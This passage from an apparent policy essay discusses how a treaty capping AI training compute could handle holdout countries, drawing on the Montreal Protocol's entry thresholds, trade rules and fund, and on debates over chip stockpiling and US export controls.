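The second difficulty is that unanimity makes every country indispensable. The last to sign could point out that the other nine stand to gain 135 between them and ask for a large part of it. If two countries tried this, there might not be enough to satisfy both. Lowering the requirement to nine members would remove each country's veto, but it would let one country benefit without joining. A trade penalty on outsiders could deal with that. In this example, any penalty greater than 3 would make joining the better choice, however many countries had already joined.

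It would make more sense for a treaty limiting training to take effect when its members hold a set share of computing power than when a set number of countries have joined. The United States and China together have about 82% of the world's AI compute. With a threshold of 80%, the treaty would need both of them and no one else, so no host could block it. With a threshold of 95%, any host or group of hosts with more than 5% could block it and demand concessions for joining. The lower threshold is better for starting the agreement, and the members could then use export rules to bring in the rest.

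An entry rule cannot remove every veto, though, because a single developer training above the cap might defeat the limit. A host that could train frontier models with its own chips and engineers would be indispensable in practice, whatever the treaty said. None of the four hosts can do this yet, and India would probably be the first.

### What the Montreal Protocol did about holdouts

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known treaty to overcome these problems. It limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. The ozone layer protects everyone, so a country that kept using CFCs could still have benefited from other countries' cuts. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

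The Montreal Protocol took effect in January 1989. It first had to be ratified by at least 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption, so it needed the big users, but no small country could delay it.

The Montreal Protocol's trade rules reversed the usual advantage of staying outside a treaty. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from non-members. They later restricted CFC exports to non-members, as well as imports from them of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. The OECD counts these restrictions among the treaty's innovations. As more countries joined, those still outside had fewer places to buy the chemicals or sell their goods.

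Some important countries, including China and India, still held back. Both used few CFCs per person but expected many more of their people to buy refrigerators, and they did not want to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. The original treaty let developing countries with low consumption delay most of their duties by ten years, but that was not enough for either government. In June 1990 the members also agreed to set up a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. It would have $160 million for its first three years, or $240 million if China and India both joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

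The additional $80 million was a small sum for two countries with more than a third of the world's people, and it could hardly have persuaded their governments by itself. This suggests that the money worked alongside the trade rules and the delay. The formula, under which a fund pays only the extra cost, would suit AI hosts well. If a site lost $1.5 billion of training business and replaced it with $1.2 billion of inference, the fund would owe $0.3 billion. The members would have to check that the host had really looked for other customers.

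A compute cap has to fall as training methods improve, and India would object each time. The training plans have not solved this problem, but the Montreal Protocol solved a similar one for ozone. Its members can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote, which since 1990 has had to include a majority of both developing and developed countries. The new limits bind all members without another round of ratification. A similar rule would give host states collective influence over the cap without giving any of them a veto.

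Other parts of the precedent transfer badly to AI training, especially the ten-year grace period. China became the world's largest producer of CFCs during that period, which was tolerable because the ozone layer responds slowly to each additional ton. In ten years the 200-megawatt site could complete 25 training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP. A coalition could let poorer hosts file their first registry reports late or postpone their share of the budget, but the cap would have to apply to them from the start.

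Detection is also harder, because a training run leaves no trace like the CFCs that scientists can measure in the air. In 2019, they used such measurements to track illegal CFC emissions to eastern China.

The title of DeSombre's (2000) study, *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol: Particularly Remarkable, and Remarkably Particular*, is a fair warning against copying the treaty wholesale. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs. Countries that host AI data centres also have a substitute for frontier training, because the same chips can run existing models, but frontier developers have nothing comparable. Above all, the United States wanted the ozone treaty and helped lead it.

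Trade rules might not bring in a reluctant great power. *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla* (Shepherd, 2014) discusses similar restrictions on trade with non-members in treaties on endangered species and hazardous waste. The United States never ratified the hazardous waste treaty, but it can still trade waste with many members because the treaty allows separate agreements with outsiders. If a training limit had the same exception, hosts that needed American chips would ask to use it.

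Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, was cautious about copying Montreal's trade rules for the climate, because restrictions strong enough to matter may lack credibility and legitimacy. He recommended separate but linked treaties for individual gases. In 2024 he and his co-authors argued in Project Syndicate for narrow, binding agreements on the Montreal model. A training limit could also start narrowly, with a registry that places little burden on hosts, and add the cap in a second agreement. Some hosts might sign the first agreement and never the second. To prevent this, the coalition could reserve its supply of new chips for countries that had signed both.

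### Buying chips before the deadline

Some of these difficulties grow as chips spread. Barnett thinks the United States and China could now agree on a limit and each bring in its allies. If AI development spread to more countries, he argues, there would be "more individual actors to appease", and fewer of them might follow either power. A few uncooperative states would be manageable, but if together they had enough untracked chips, nobody could enforce the limit.

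A country's absolute number of chips matters more here than its share of the world total. Barnett notes that smaller countries' holdings are growing quickly, even though most chips are in the United States. If the world had ten times as many chips, a country with 1% of them could do ten times as much training as it could with 1% today. He also considers wide proliferation practically irreversible, because finding scattered chips is much harder than tracking new ones as they leave a handful of factories.

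Governments that expected a limit would have an incentive to stockpile chips. Chinese companies did something similar after the United States restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, stockpiling chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the legal threshold. The US government took a year to close this loophole, and Nvidia earned more than $9 billion in China during that time, according to Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*.

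A stockpile of chips would weaken a coalition's main threat, an export ban. At the 15% annual failure rate assumed earlier, the owner of 200,000 chips would need 30,000 replacements a year, so 100,000 spare chips would keep the site at full size for more than three years. The spares would cost about $3 billion, half as much as the chips already running. During those years an export ban would prevent growth but barely reduce the host's income. If developers were also moving to holdouts, the host could recover the cost quickly.

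The coalition could reduce the incentive to acquire chips before a limit takes effect by choosing an early reference date. The Montreal Protocol measured most developed countries' cuts against their consumption in 1986, the year before the treaty, so none of them could gain a larger allowance by using more CFCs during the final talks. Developing countries' reference years were 1995 to 1997, still in the future, so they could increase their allowance by using more in the meantime. If a training limit allocated new chips according to past holdings, it should use a date before the talks began. The Gulf states would object because they want their plans to count, while Malaysia would mostly approve.

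A reference date would not stop a host that had already decided to stay out, because such a host would not care about its allowance. Early export controls might stop it, but they would also penalise hosts that were merely building on schedule, and a sudden restriction could start a rush to buy.

### Whether exporting chips helps or hinders a limit

Barnett's argument implies that the United States should be slow to supply other countries with large numbers of chips. Egan argues for supplying them. She would keep the most powerful clusters in the United States and its closest allies, and let American companies provide smaller amounts of computing power to much of the world. Those companies could then set rules for use, security and monitoring. She adds that customers can replace software fairly easily but rarely replace a whole data centre, so the company that builds one keeps its influence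 for a long time.

Her precedent is the American position in global finance. In 2012 the United States used its influence over SWIFT, the messaging network that connects the world's banks, to cut off Iranian banks. Many people credit this with bringing Iran to the nuclear agreement of 2015. The United States could do this because so much of the world's banking depended on SWIFT.

Using such power also gives other countries a reason to escape it. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on chip exports to most countries. A Polish deputy prime minister called the rule "incomprehensible", and India and Israel were also unhappy with their treatment, according to Egan. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before it had done much to restrict anyone. Egan reports that European and Gulf governments have been looking for computing power that depends less on American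 suppliers. A coalition that threatened hosts every year would encourage them to buy Chinese chips as soon as China could supply enough.

Barnett and Egan both prefer remote access through large cloud companies to selling chips directly to many small buyers, in Barnett's case because it keeps the hardware in a few places that inspectors can find. Both would be more comfortable with an Amazon data centre in Saudi Arabia than with the same chips in fifty Saudi companies. They differ on how much hardware should go abroad, partly because Egan is mainly concerned with American leadership and Barnett with keeping a future halt possible.

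Whether the exports would help a limit depends mostly on whether the United States joins it. If it stayed out, the United States, not the coalition, would hold the control Egan describes. China would have particular reason to worry that the United States was moving its largest runs to friendly countries, so American exports could make China harder to satisfy even if they made the host states easier to satisfy.

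In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) want to use American control over computing power to win China's agreement as well. They argue that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development unless both sides slow down. Host states would be essential to that threat, because Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad that they cannot buy at home.

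Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates how much difference this could make by comparing the computing power in the United States with all that Chinese companies can use, including what they rent abroad. If Washington strictly enforced its rules on smuggling and remote access and withdrew licences for one of Nvidia's better chips, the American advantage in 2027 would rise from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030 it could be anywhere from 5 to 17 times, depending mainly on how many chips China made itself. The threat would therefore be more reliable in the next year or two than at the end of the decade.

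The threat of tighter American chip controls might not be very believable even now. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argues that fear of trade disruption had already led Washington to loosen its controls. Rhodium Group expects concern about Chinese retaliation to keep American policy somewhere between strict enforcement and deal-making. China would also have to believe that the pressure would stop once it agreed, or it would have no reason to make a deal. According to the Center for American Progress, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "We can't pause" because China would not.

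Malaysia and its neighbours would bear much of the cost of throttling, and would gain most if the threat worked and Washington then relaxed its rules. Rhodium's alternative scenario, in which Chinese companies rent American computing power only through the big American cloud providers, would let Malaysia keep much of its Chinese business. The cloud providers could also refuse any training run above an agreed cap. Beijing would presumably want its own inspectors or records rather than leave Amazon and Microsoft to police Chinese developers.

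American officials could prepare for a limit by attaching conditions to the exports they already approve. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended using chips as leverage in deals with other countries. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, want the government's export programme to serve as economic statecraft and stop approving deals that companies would make anyway. The most useful condition would be the host's written consent to inspections and to any later cap that also binds American developers. A host would give up nothing until a limit existed, so its consent would be much easier to obtain before the chips arrived than afterwards.
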